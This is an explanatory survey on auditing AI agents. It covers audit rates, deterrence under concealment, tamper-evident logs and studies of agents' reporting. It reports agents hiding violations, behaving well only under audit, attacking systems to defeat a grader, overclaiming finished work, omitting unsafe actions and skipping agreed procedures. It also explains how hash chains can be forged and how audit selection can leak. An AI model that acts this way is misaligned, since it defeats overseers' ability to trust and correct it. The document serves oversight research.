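One of their examples has two kinds of applicant, those entitled to a low amount and those entitled to a high one. A low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and a false high claim incurs a penalty of 4 if audited. An applicant entitled to the low amount gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4*a* on average by lying, where *a* is the audit rate for high claims. At *a* = ¼ the two are equal, and the pessimistic auditor has to assume that indifferent applicants lie. The auditor should therefore check slightly more than a quarter of high claims, and no low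 ones, since nobody gains by falsely claiming the smaller amount. The problem has no exact optimum, because any rate above a quarter can be lowered slightly and still deter lying.

Das and colleagues also find that, under certain assumptions, an auditor who publishes a simple schedule of rates in advance can do as well as one who adjusts the rates after seeing the week's claims.

The purchasing firm could apply this to the labels its agent puts on orders. If "urgent" lets the agent skip the competing quotes and "standard" does not, the firm should check urgent orders more often, but it should be careful not to leave other shortcuts unguarded. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives an example in which an applicant can fake an income report, fake an asset report or make a real improvement, which costs 0.6. With a 5% chance of detection on each report, faking costs 0.4 for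 income and 0.3 for assets, including the expected penalty, so the applicant fakes the asset report. With a 40% chance on each, faking costs 1.1 for income and 1.0 for assets, so the applicant improves instead. Raising the rate for assets alone would lead the applicant to fake the income report, which would still cost only 0.4.

An agent's own labels are a poor basis for choosing what to audit when their only effect is to attract scrutiny. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model that reports which factors influenced a decision, such as a hiring choice, where the auditor checks each factor in proportion to its reported importance. The model's best strategy is to report that no factor mattered, since that triggers no checks. A bonus for complete reports removes the incentive to report nothing, but the model then benefits from exaggerating the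 importance of factors that played no part. A firm that audits only the payments its agent describes as unusual has the same problem, and should keep some checks that do not depend on anything the agent writes.

### What concealment does to deterrence

If deterrence depends on the product of audit rate, detection probability and penalty, the cheapest policy is to audit very rarely and impose very large penalties. Saig and colleagues find a similar result in their model of contracts. If a customer can promise unlimited payments that depend on the outcome of an inspection, the customer can push the expected cost of inspecting towards zero. The model has no equilibrium unless Saig and colleagues limit either the payments or the customer's power to commit.

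Such schemes are limited when applied to people, because an employee can lose only so much. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) points out that this limit need not apply to an AI agent, because its developer writes the training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. But the developer still has to act on evidence, which the agent may be able to alter.

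In one model, an agent chooses whether to take an authorised or an unauthorised action, and how much effort to spend hiding an unauthorised one. The developer commits in advance to the probability of using each possible evaluator. More auditing deters some violations, but it also makes agents that still violate hide their violations better. This second effect can be large enough that the catch rate, the probability of detecting an agent that still violates, falls as auditing rises.

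Auditing more often can catch fewer violations if it leads an agent to hide them better. Suppose that at a 10% audit rate an agent makes little effort to hide its violations, and an audit detects 80% of them. The auditor then catches 8% of all violations. When the auditor doubles the rate to 20%, the agent hides its violations more carefully and an audit detects only 30% of them, so the share caught falls to 6%. An organisation that judges its agents by the number of violations it catches could easily mistake this drop for better conduct. Harm to outsiders can also rise if the hiding itself does damage.

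Gans and Holden show that rare random audits deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn before it acts whether it will face an audit.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

Deterrence depends on evidence surviving the agent's attempts to hide a violation. Each way of hiding a violation gives a ratio of the agent's net gain to the remaining probability of detection. The audit rate that deters is the largest of these ratios divided by the penalty. Suppose a violation gains the agent 1, and erasing every trace reduces that gain by 0.4. The net gain is 0.6 and the probability of detection is zero, so the ratio is infinite and no penalty or audit rate will deter the agent. The developer has to preserve better evidence, make hiding harder or reduce the gain from the violation.

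If the firm selects cases for audit before the agent acts, the agent may be able to find out which ones were selected. If finding out reduces its payoff by 0.1, and it gains 1 from each violation and violates only in unaudited cases, its expected gain at an audit rate of *a* is 1 − *a*. Finding out is therefore worthwhile whenever 1 − *a* exceeds 0.1. To deter this, the firm would have to audit at least 90% of cases. A larger penalty would not help, because the agent never incurs it. Policies that reduce the number of audits by making penalties severe are the most vulnerable to this strategy.

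Penalties that only take back the reward also fail in a more ordinary case, when an agent's task has no legitimate solution. Stopping then earns the agent nothing, while cheating earns it something unless it is caught. Gans and Holden conclude that this condition, together with a grader fixed in advance, failed in the OpenAI incident, although the evidence of the main violation survived. One remedy is to give credit for stopping. The purchasing firm can do the equivalent by telling the agent that "no supplier meets the price ceiling" is an acceptable result.

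The economists' trade-off between frequency and severity may also fail in training, because a model learns only from penalties it actually receives, and a rare one may hardly ever come up, however severe. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits curb rent-seeking (pursuing gains without producing anything of value). That result comes from a computational sandbox and mostly from models with one to two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it may not apply to the agents firms deploy.

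### Keeping the selection secret

A leak about which actions an auditor will check weakens deterrence and makes the audit's statistics unreliable. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) calculates how unreliable they become.

If an auditor checks a random fraction of an agent's tasks and reweights the results as described above, the estimate of misbehaviour is unbiased as long as the agent's behaviour does not depend on which tasks are selected. If the agent can tell that a particular task is being audited and behaves well on it, the estimate is too low. The largest possible bias is (1 − ε) × *D*, where ε is the audit rate and *D* measures how well the agent can tell audited tasks from unaudited ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

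Zhu and colleagues simulated 500 tasks with an audit rate of 20% and told an artificial agent which tasks would be audited. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of tasks, but the auditor estimated a violation rate of 0.0%, with a 95% upper limit of 6.1%.

Auditing more tasks does not fix this. The estimate becomes somewhat more accurate because the bias shrinks as the audit rate rises, but the margin of error shrinks too, and the true rate falls outside it after fewer tasks. This leaves the auditor far too confident in the estimate.

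It is less clear how far real agents exploit such leaks. Zhu and colleagues built a monitor on which even silent audits added a delay that an agent could in principle detect. They also planted an instruction in the agent's input to hold back if an audit notice appeared. GPT-4.1 mini partly followed it, attempting violations about 7.5 percentage points less often when it saw the notice. Planted instructions that referred to timing had no effect. The experiment does not establish that a model would look for signs of an audit without being told to, and GPT-4.1 mini is now an old and small model.

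The easiest way to keep an agent from learning which calls will be checked is to select them afterwards. If the purchasing firm draws its 200 calls at midnight, the agent can't find out during the day which ones they will be. This works only if the records needed for the check still exist at midnight, and it comes too late for payments that nobody can reverse. An approval gate or a blocking monitor has to decide before the action goes through, so the firm should make sure that the agent sees the same thing whether or not someone is checking. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) makes a related case for tests before deployment, arguing that hiding from an AI whether a task is a test helps both to screen out bad systems and to discipline them.

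### Announcing audits when the agent can reach the record

According to deterrence theory, organisations should tell the agent that audits happen but keep secret which actions they will check. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) describes a situation in which the belief that someone will check makes matters worse.

A mean field game is a model of many similar players, each of whom reacts to the crowd as a whole rather than to particular individuals. Graber uses one to analyse the OpenAI incident, in which agents expected a grader to examine how they had obtained their answers and attacked another company's systems largely to learn about or defeat that check. In the model, attacking is worthwhile only if an agent's belief that the check exists is above a threshold:

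hazard / (hazard + individual reach + collective reach).

The hazard is the danger an agent sees in attacking. Individual reach measures how far one agent can alter the record, and collective reach measures how far the whole group can. If the hazard is 1, individual reach is 1 and collective reach is 3, the threshold is 1/5, so an agent that thinks a check is even 25% likely is above the threshold and has reason to attack. If nobody can alter the record, the threshold rises to 1. No agent can think a check more than 100% likely, so none attacks, whatever its other characteristics.

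A deployer can therefore try to change what agents believe about checks, how much of the record they can reach, and how risky an attack looks. It is best to start with the record, so that agents cannot edit their own logs by the time audits are announced. Once the record is out of reach, announcing audits no longer gives agents a reason to attack it, and the advice from deterrence theory applies again.

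Graber built the model after the fact to fit one incident, and reports that the first version did not match the record. The model also leaves out the few agents whose discoveries the others relied on. The threshold remained through all the later refinements, but it is better treated as a useful argument than as an estimate of what another group of agents would do.

### Does a penalty mean anything to a model?

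Kolt's point that employees' incentives do not carry over to AI agents raises an objection to all of this. When the firm's auditor finds a false invoice and cuts off the agent's access to the bank, the agent need not care, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same, so *F* is zero in the deterrence condition.

The objection is largely right about a single deployed agent, but the best reply concerns how the model was trained. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) treats training as a form of selection. A model in training tries many behaviours, and those that earn more reward than average become more frequent. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects makes detectable cheating rarer, but undetected cheating is still rewarded and so can spread, even if the model does not fear the penalty.

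Hochberg's model has four possible actions: honest work, open cheating, concealed cheating and reporting that a task cannot be solved. Suppose a task is unsolvable, the reward for success is 1, cheating lowers the payoff by 0.05 and hiding it lowers the payoff by another 0.1. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. Open cheating then earns 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, concealed cheating earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.55, and reporting that the task is unsolvable earns 0, so training favours concealed cheating. Concealed cheating would earn less than reporting only if the monitor caught more than 85% of it.

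This can look like success, because the monitor flags fewer tasks as concealed cheating replaces open cheating. If concealed cheating is very rare at first, the penalty may appear to work for a long time before cheating returns in a form that is harder to detect.

A fine on top of the lost reward helps only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest cases in the example above, the fine must exceed 0.55 / (0.30 − 0.05), or 2.2 times the reward. A smaller fine only widens the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also finds an upper limit on how large a penalty can usefully be. In its model, honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake, while systems that only appear aligned, or escape control, avoid penalties. Past a certain point, a heavier penalty favours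 appearing aligned over complying, and in some conditions no size of penalty favours compliance.

Hochberg considers two alternatives. The first is to remove the reward for cheating altogether, for instance by repairing the flaw that made it possible. This removes the advantage of hiding it, but developers can repair only the flaws they know about. The second is to reward honest reports that a task is unsolvable, which can also work if the reward is large enough and someone checks a share of the reports. This is similar to Gans and Holden's credit for stopping, which they arrived at in a different way.

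The argument is mainly theoretical. Hochberg cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. With prolonged training, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed its intent. This supports the mechanism but does not show how common the result is in the commercial models that firms use. Hochberg also says that the OpenAI incident does not establish that training had selected for concealment there.

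Mentioning checks in a deployed model's instructions may also change its behaviour, but the evidence that this deters cheating is mixed. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which set agents 20 small coding tasks, a stated threat of review deterred one of the models registered for the test, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) told agents that a human auditor was reading their shared chat. Posts about the agents' own tasks doubled, and many reported a faulty test, as if the agents were addressing the auditor. Cheating fell slightly, though that comparison was exploratory. A firm should therefore state its rules explicitly before it adds threats of review.

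The purchasing firm does not train the model, but it can still select slightly for concealment. If it tries three versions of the agent and keeps the one its monitor flags least, that version may follow the rules best, or the monitor may be missing its violations. To tell which, staff need a random sample that played no part in the choice. Hochberg notes that the amount of auditing needed to detect concealed cheating grows at least in inverse proportion to how common the cheating is, which agrees with the 3/*p* rule. At one violation in 10,000 calls, the firm would need 150 days per version to be fairly sure of finding even one violation, so it would do better to compare the versions on high-risk calls.

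## Record designs: logs an auditor can rely on

A firm that checks a sample of yesterday's tool calls needs a usable record of each one. Software can log a lot without producing such records. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined an open-source agent framework called ZeroClaw and found logging code in 68 of its 200 source files, but no structured trail of the agent's actions. Scattered log lines may help a programmer find a bug, but an auditor needs an entry for every action, with the same fields each time, stored where the agent cannot change it.

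### What an entry must hold

A complete entry for the purchasing agent's €4,200 payment could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | purchasing-agent-07, version 3.2, using bank credential K-15 | Who acted? |
| Delegating person | Warehouse manager, user 118 | On whose authority? |
| Task | T-52: keep packaging in stock and pay invoices that match orders | On whose authority? |
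| Policy decision | Allowed at 10:02:11 under payment policy version 4 (approved supplier, below €5,000, matches order 640) | On whose authority? |
| Tool | Bank transfer | What did the agent do? |
| Full arguments | €4,200.00 to the account ending 3021, for invoice 881 | What did the agent do? |
| Time | 4 March, sent 10:02:12, answered 10:02:13 | What did the agent do? |
| Result | Bank accepted the transfer, reference B-7731 | What effect did it have? |
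| Writer of the entry | Payment gateway | Can the auditor rely on the entry? |

The auditor compares this entry with the agent's daily summary to check whether the agent reported the payment truthfully. The result is only the bank's first reply, but the auditor can use the reference to look up what happened to the transfer afterwards.

Some current proposals leave out the full arguments. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, is drafting an agent identity document known as AIMS. Zhao points out that its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Likewise, the sample action record in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) identifies a calendar service and the operation "create event", but not the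 event. An auditor could not tell from a payment record of this kind whether €4,200 or €42,000 had left the account.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no log entry contains, nobody can check the rule from the log, however many events it holds. For example, a purchasing firm that logs 20,000 entries a day but never records the receiving account cannot show from the log that its agent paid only approved accounts.

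The log also needs to record actions that did not go through. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor cannot tell that the first attempt was stopped.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that requires two entries for every payment made by a system that EU law classes as high-risk. The first is written before the payment and records the authorisation decision, and the second is written afterwards and records the result. An entry written only afterwards would not show that any check came first. The format labels each entry as written before or after the action. Because that label is only as reliable as the software that writes it, the format also allows a timestamp from an outside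 authority.

Nian and colleagues group the requirements for an audit into five properties, each of which can fail while the others hold:

- **Action recoverability:** the log has an entry for each relevant action, with enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers.
- **Policy checkability:** the entries contain every field that the firm's rules depend on.
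- **Responsibility attribution:** an auditor can trace an action back through any other agents to a person.
- **Evidence integrity:** the record has protection against later changes.

One scale for log integrity has four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-linked and signed. It measures how hard it is to change a record once it is written, but not whether the record was true to begin with, which depends on who wrote it.

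### Who can alter each record

The purchasing firm has up to four sources of evidence about the payment, here in order from weakest to strongest:

| Source | Who can alter or falsify it | Use in auditing the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | A claim to check |
| Files in the agent's workspace | The agent and any program it runs | Clues to what the agent was working from |
| Platform's log | Whoever controls the platform | Good evidence of what the agent asked the bank to do |
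| Counterparty record | The bank | Best evidence that the money moved |

A log's location matters more than its name. If the agent can write to the folder that contains the platform's log, that log is no more reliable than the other files in the agent's workspace. According to Surapani and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST wants logs that agent systems cannot tamper with, and lists the integrity of audit trails among the current gaps.

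The ranking also depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. The bank's record is the best evidence of where the money went, but it doesn't show why the agent chose that supplier.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None did. Three kept an append-only log, but that same software wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code, but a model from another company also found that none passed.

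Figuera (2026) similarly objects in *Notarized Agents* that commercial monitoring products collect their data from the agent's own process or its operator's infrastructure, where a fault or an intruder can corrupt both the action and its record. Figuera proposes that the service receiving a call should sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the firm could then forge the bank's receipt for the €4,200.

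The main obstacle is that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts, as Figuera acknowledges. A service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false one. For now, a deployer has to rely mostly on records that counterparties produce for other purposes, such as bank statements, mail delivery logs and suppliers' order confirmations.

### Comparing two records

Suppose the platform's log and the bank's record each list 200 payments for 4 March. Comparing the totals would uncover nothing, but matching the payments one by one gives a different picture:

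| Payment | Platform's log | Bank's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-7731 | €4,200 | €4,200 | Match |
| B-7754 | No entry | €900 | Missing from the log |
| For invoice 902 | €310 | No entry | Logged, but the bank has no such payment |
| Another 198 payments | Present | Present | Match |

The auditor has to check the bank's record against the log to find the €900 payment missing from the log, and check the log against the bank's record to find the €310 payment that may have failed or never existed.

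An auditor can discover that a log omits an action long before finding out why. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a mail server delivered four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contained only three. The agent might have sent the unlogged email by a route that the log did not cover, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the same account. Zhao does not decide whether the agent complied until another record, such as the mail server's identifier for the program that connected, shows who sent the email.

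Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on coding agents. They kept a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the software that ran each agent, and compared it in both directions with the software's own record. In one set of runs, they fixed every comparison rule before any of the records existed, then altered 66 records by removing, rewriting or inventing one item in each. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

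The ledger also exposed a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. Those records contained no false entries and no sign that anything was missing. The rejected calls never ran, so a gap like this would not hide a payment, but it could hide an attempt to make one. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

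A deployer can use the same method on an agent's self-report. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a design in which the platform signs a receipt for each tool call and compares the receipts with the agent's claims. The comparison exposes calls that the agent invented or left out, as well as misreported results, such as when the purchasing agent reports five quotes but the receipt records three. This check is easy to run, but it doesn't protect against a faulty or dishonest platform.

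Comparison works only for actions that the second record must capture. If the agent can also pay by card on a supplier's website, the statement for the firm's main account will not include those payments. The firm should therefore make the agent pay through a single account and reconcile that account routinely. Even then, as Zhao notes, no set of records can prove that nothing bypassed all of them.

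### Borrowed credentials and delegated work

The bank's record is the firm's strongest evidence of what happened to the money. If the purchasing agent logs in to the bank as the warehouse manager, that record will wrongly show that the manager made the payment.

Each agent should have its own credential, and the log should separately record the person it works for. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft for agent platforms, gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If identifiers were reused, last year's payments could appear to belong to an agent that started work this year. An early version of AIMS (IETF, 2026) requires audit trails to include the user or system an agent acts for.

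Attribution gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent hands invoice 881 to a second agent, which makes the payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record for such cases:

- An **interaction record** contains the manager's instruction to keep packaging in stock and pay matching invoices.
- A **delegation record** states that at 10:01 the purchasing agent authorised the second agent to pay invoice 881, and that this authority expires at 10:30.
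- An **action record** describes the payment at 10:02.
- An **authorisation transition record** captures a change in permissions, such as the manager raising the payment limit to €5,000 on 2 March.

All the records share a trace number, and each one refers to the record that led to it, so an auditor can work back from the payment through the delegation to the manager's instruction. By replaying the permission changes in order, the auditor can also find out which limit applied at 10:02, even if someone has changed it since.

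Without a delegation record, the auditor can see which agent paid but not which agent asked it to. Nian and colleagues had this problem with their own recording software, which captured the agent that made each call but only part of the delegation chain behind it.

The chain may also cross company boundaries. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company may have a log of its own step, but the user needs linked records to find out at which step the requirement for a cheap flight was lost and whom to ask for a refund.

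The architecture is still a draft by two individuals. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. Kühlewind and Birkholz also state that the architecture cannot help when a service refuses to record what happened, or when all the parties collude.

### A hash chain with three entries

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has edited the log since the platform wrote it. The usual tool is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Sharif's format uses hashes of 64 characters, which are shortened to four here:

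| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, read invoice 881 | None | a3f1 |
| 2 | 10:02, paid €4,200 | a3f1 | 7c0e |
| 3 | 10:05, marked invoice 881 as paid | 7c0e | e952 |

Suppose someone later changes the amount in entry 2 to €2,400. The auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 19bd. Entry 3 still contains 7c0e, so the auditor knows that the log has changed.

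A careful forger would also replace 7c0e with 19bd in entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3 from e952 to, say, 5d48, but no later entry contains the old value, so the chain is consistent again. In a longer log the forger would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry, which a computer can do very quickly.

The firm therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere the forger cannot reach. If the auditor received e952 at 10:06, a chain that now ends in 5d48 must be a forgery. One hash is enough, because it depends on every entry before it. It also exposes the removal of the final entry, which would otherwise leave no broken link. The auditor still needs a backup to find out what the original entry contained.

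Entries added since the last outside copy have no such protection. If the purchasing firm sends its auditor a hash every hour, someone could rewrite the records of up to about 830 of the day's 20,000 calls before the firm sends the next hash. Signing the entries does not solve this if the platform holds the signing key, because whoever controls the platform can rewrite and re-sign them.

A hash chain cannot expose an event that the platform never logged. If the platform had left the payment out of the log, the entry for reading the invoice would be followed by the entry for marking it as paid, and the link between them would be correct. If the platform had recorded €2,400 from the start, the chain would preserve the wrong amount.

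Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and made the software write false records as it ran, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Zhao proves the point about omissions more generally by comparing a history in which every payment followed the rules with one in which the agent made the same payments plus a forbidden one that it left out of its log. The log, hashes and signatures are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these can reliably confirm that every payment followed the rules. The firm still has to compare its log with the bank's record, however strong its cryptography is.

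### Overheads and limits in tests

Protected logging appears to add very little delay. Nian and colleagues tested a software layer that checks each tool call before it runs, then writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. For the purchasing agent, that would add up to less than three minutes a day across 20,000 calls, while a single model response can take 1 to 30 seconds. The same layer blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

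In *Right to History*, Zhang measured even lower overheads, with a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action. The software could handle about 400 actions a second. It arranges hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs, then does the same with the results until one hash remains. This lets a firm prove that an entry is in the log without handing over the others. In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The purchasing firm could show a supplier that the log contains its payment without revealing what it paid anyone else.

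These speeds come from short tests on new, almost empty logs. The current version reloads the hashes of all earlier entries each time it adds one, so it slows down as the log grows. Zhang tried to test it with 100,000 entries and found this impractical. The purchasing agent would log that many entries in five days. Zhang designed the software for personal use, with at most a few thousand actions a day, and expects that better engineering can remove the bottleneck.

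The design also has gaps. Someone with full administrative control of the computer can rebuild the entire log. Storing hashes outside the computer would expose this, but Zhang has not yet implemented it. When an agent runs a command, the software records whatever result the agent submits, without verifying it. The log also omits attempts to act outside an agent's permissions. In one test, five of 20 attempted actions were out of bounds, and none of the five appeared in the log. Zhang left these attempts out deliberately, and suggests logging them as an option. For an organisation that audits its agents, logging them should be the default, because repeated attempts to exceed permissions are a warning sign.

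Most evidence on how existing systems perform on the five properties is indirect. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of which they classed as critical. In 64% of cases, the problem was a tool that accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue, plausibly, that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they did not measure the records. Dai and colleagues' audit of sixteen frameworks is more direct but covers only one property.

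Nian and colleagues also examined what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. They embedded statistical signals in the text that cooperating agents wrote, so that an auditor could tell which agent wrote which passage. This worked for 82% to 87% of the text. In a harder test without agent identifiers, attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method might help with a report that several agents wrote together, but it cannot restore a lost record of a payment.

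Nian and colleagues built the tools used in all these tests, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of any deployed system.

### What to keep and what to leave out

Storage is a modest expense. If each entry is 2 kilobytes, the purchasing firm's log grows by 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year. The payloads behind those entries (emails, invoices, web pages and written reasoning) would add about 1.5 terabytes a year at an average of 200 kilobytes per call, which most firms can still afford.

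Privacy and security are more serious concerns. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is a valuable target because it may contain the full task, the agent's reasoning, personal data the agent retrieved and details from its access tokens. An intruder could learn more from the log than from any single system the agent uses. The platform should remove passwords and keys before it writes an entry, and record only an identifier for the credential the agent used, such as K-15.

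Sharif suggests putting hashes in the log and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control, as do Kühlewind and Birkholz. An auditor who obtains an invoice can then recalculate its hash and confirm that it is the one the agent read.

Sharif's format also logs only a hash of a tool call's arguments and stores the content separately. If the stored content of a payment instruction is lost, the auditor has only the hash and cannot tell who received the money. Arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the amount and the receiving account, should therefore remain readable in the log.

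Hashes also protect short fields poorly. Someone who knows the account numbers of the firm's 300 suppliers can hash all 300 and see which one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the firm keeps that value secret.

Even the links between records can reveal information. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an outside company that receives a trace number from a firm may be able to work out the size and shape of the workflow behind it, or connect a user's activity across several services. They suggest that the firm replace the chain of delegation at its boundary with an identifier that only the firm can look up.

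The firm may also have to delete personal data from a log it is supposed to leave unchanged. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted entry with a tombstone, a marker that keeps the entry's original hash so that auditors can still verify the rest of the chain. Someone could use tombstones to remove inconvenient evidence, so each one needs a stated reason and a reviewer. If the personal data is only in a separately stored payload, the firm can delete it without changing the chain.

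The purchasing firm could sensibly record every field of the sample entry for all 20,000 calls and keep every payload for 30 days. After that, it could keep only the payloads of the 400 daily high-risk calls and of a random sample of the rest. The law may also set a minimum retention period.

The firm should also keep whatever the agent read before each high-risk call, including the results of routine lookups, such as the cheaper supplier's email about the three-week delay. The shared trace number makes this material easy to find.

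With selective recording, a firm may delete a payload after one month and then need it to investigate a problem discovered after two. Nian and colleagues recommend selective recording to limit cost and intrusion, but they have not established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. The firm can at least prevent the agent from influencing which payloads are kept.

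## Experiments on whether agents report truthfully what they did

If the log is complete, the purchasing firm can check every line of its agent's daily summary against it. Researchers have made the same comparison in thousands of test runs. They give an agent a task in an environment that records each tool call, ask it for a final report, and compare the report with the record.

Suppose an agent reports that it checked 30 invoices against their orders, but the log contains only 22 checks. A mismatch like this can have several causes.

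- **Error:** the agent was mistaken. Perhaps a tool returned the same eight invoices twice and the agent counted them again.
- **Overclaiming:** the agent reported work that its own transcript shows it did not do, whatever the reason.
- **Concealment:** the agent knew it had skipped eight invoices and worded the report so that nobody would find out.

Overclaiming and concealment overlap, since an agent can overclaim by mistake or on purpose. Researchers can establish overclaiming from a transcript alone, but to establish concealment they also need evidence that the agent knew the truth and that this knowledge shaped what it wrote.

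### Claims of finished work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five long review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. The tasks were feasible, and the model could always handle the text of all the files at once. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent.

Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. Their final reports dealt with the gap as follows:

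| Final report | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 53% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 20% |

In the other 366 runs, the agent opened every file. Even if it claimed a complete review in all of these runs, fewer than half of its claims of a complete review (366 of 775) were true.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 58% of these defects when they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% when they had opened every file. They missed even more (77%) when they admitted a gap, but in those cases they had warned the reader.

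Among incomplete runs, the share with a misleading report (one that made a false claim or left a gap unmentioned) ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models from the same company did no better. Agents completed more reviews when they were required to split the work among sub-agents, but in 83% to 100% of the runs that were still incomplete, depending on the model, they did not disclose this.

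This design deliberately tests only whether an agent overclaims, not why. The agent had the evidence in its context, but it could make the same false statement either because it lost track of which files it had opened or because it was hiding that it had not opened them all. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that merely look complete, though they did not test this.

The format of the report can greatly affect how often agents falsely claim success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined what agents report after a tool has visibly failed. Across six models and 3,600 responses labelled by people, agents falsely reported success 22.8% of the time under ordinary instructions and 9.3% when told to be transparent. The rate fell to 0.8% with an "evidence contract", a structured format for reporting evidence.

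### Unsafe actions left out

A report can also mislead by omission. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, exposed agents to harmless faults, such as a missing file or an unavailable web page. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, such as reading unrelated private files or emailing a stranger. Agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. Some of the omitted behaviours were plans the agents never completed, but agents also left out 41% of the unsafe behaviours they successfully carried out.

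The software around the model affected what the agent disclosed. Agents using GPT-5 reported 86% of their unsafe behaviours in OpenAI's Codex and 54% in Magentic-One. Yet Codex also accounted for 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims that Jha and colleagues found with GPT-5. An agent that discloses its risky actions may still misstate its results, so a deployer has to test for both.

At least one of the false reports looks like a simple mistake. An agent requested a dataset, received a web page instead, analysed the page's code as if it were the data and reported the results as findings. The experimental design detects false claims and missing actions, but it does not establish whether the agent knew about them.

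### Procedures agreed to and skipped

Sometimes an auditor needs to know how the agent did the work, for instance whether it masked personal data before analysing a file. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared how often agents agreed to follow a procedure with how often their tool calls showed that they had. Compliance varied greatly by task:

| Procedure | Average compliance, six models |
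|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysis | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for every decision | 97% |

In ten sessions of the file-reading task, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure every time and never followed it.

However, the 0% compliance rate depends heavily on the prompt. It comes from the plainest wording, which Shin summarises as "check these files". When the prompt explicitly banned reading files in batches, compliance rose to 100% for two models and at least 90% for two more, but stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. A single correction also fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The models are now old, and Shin did the study alone.

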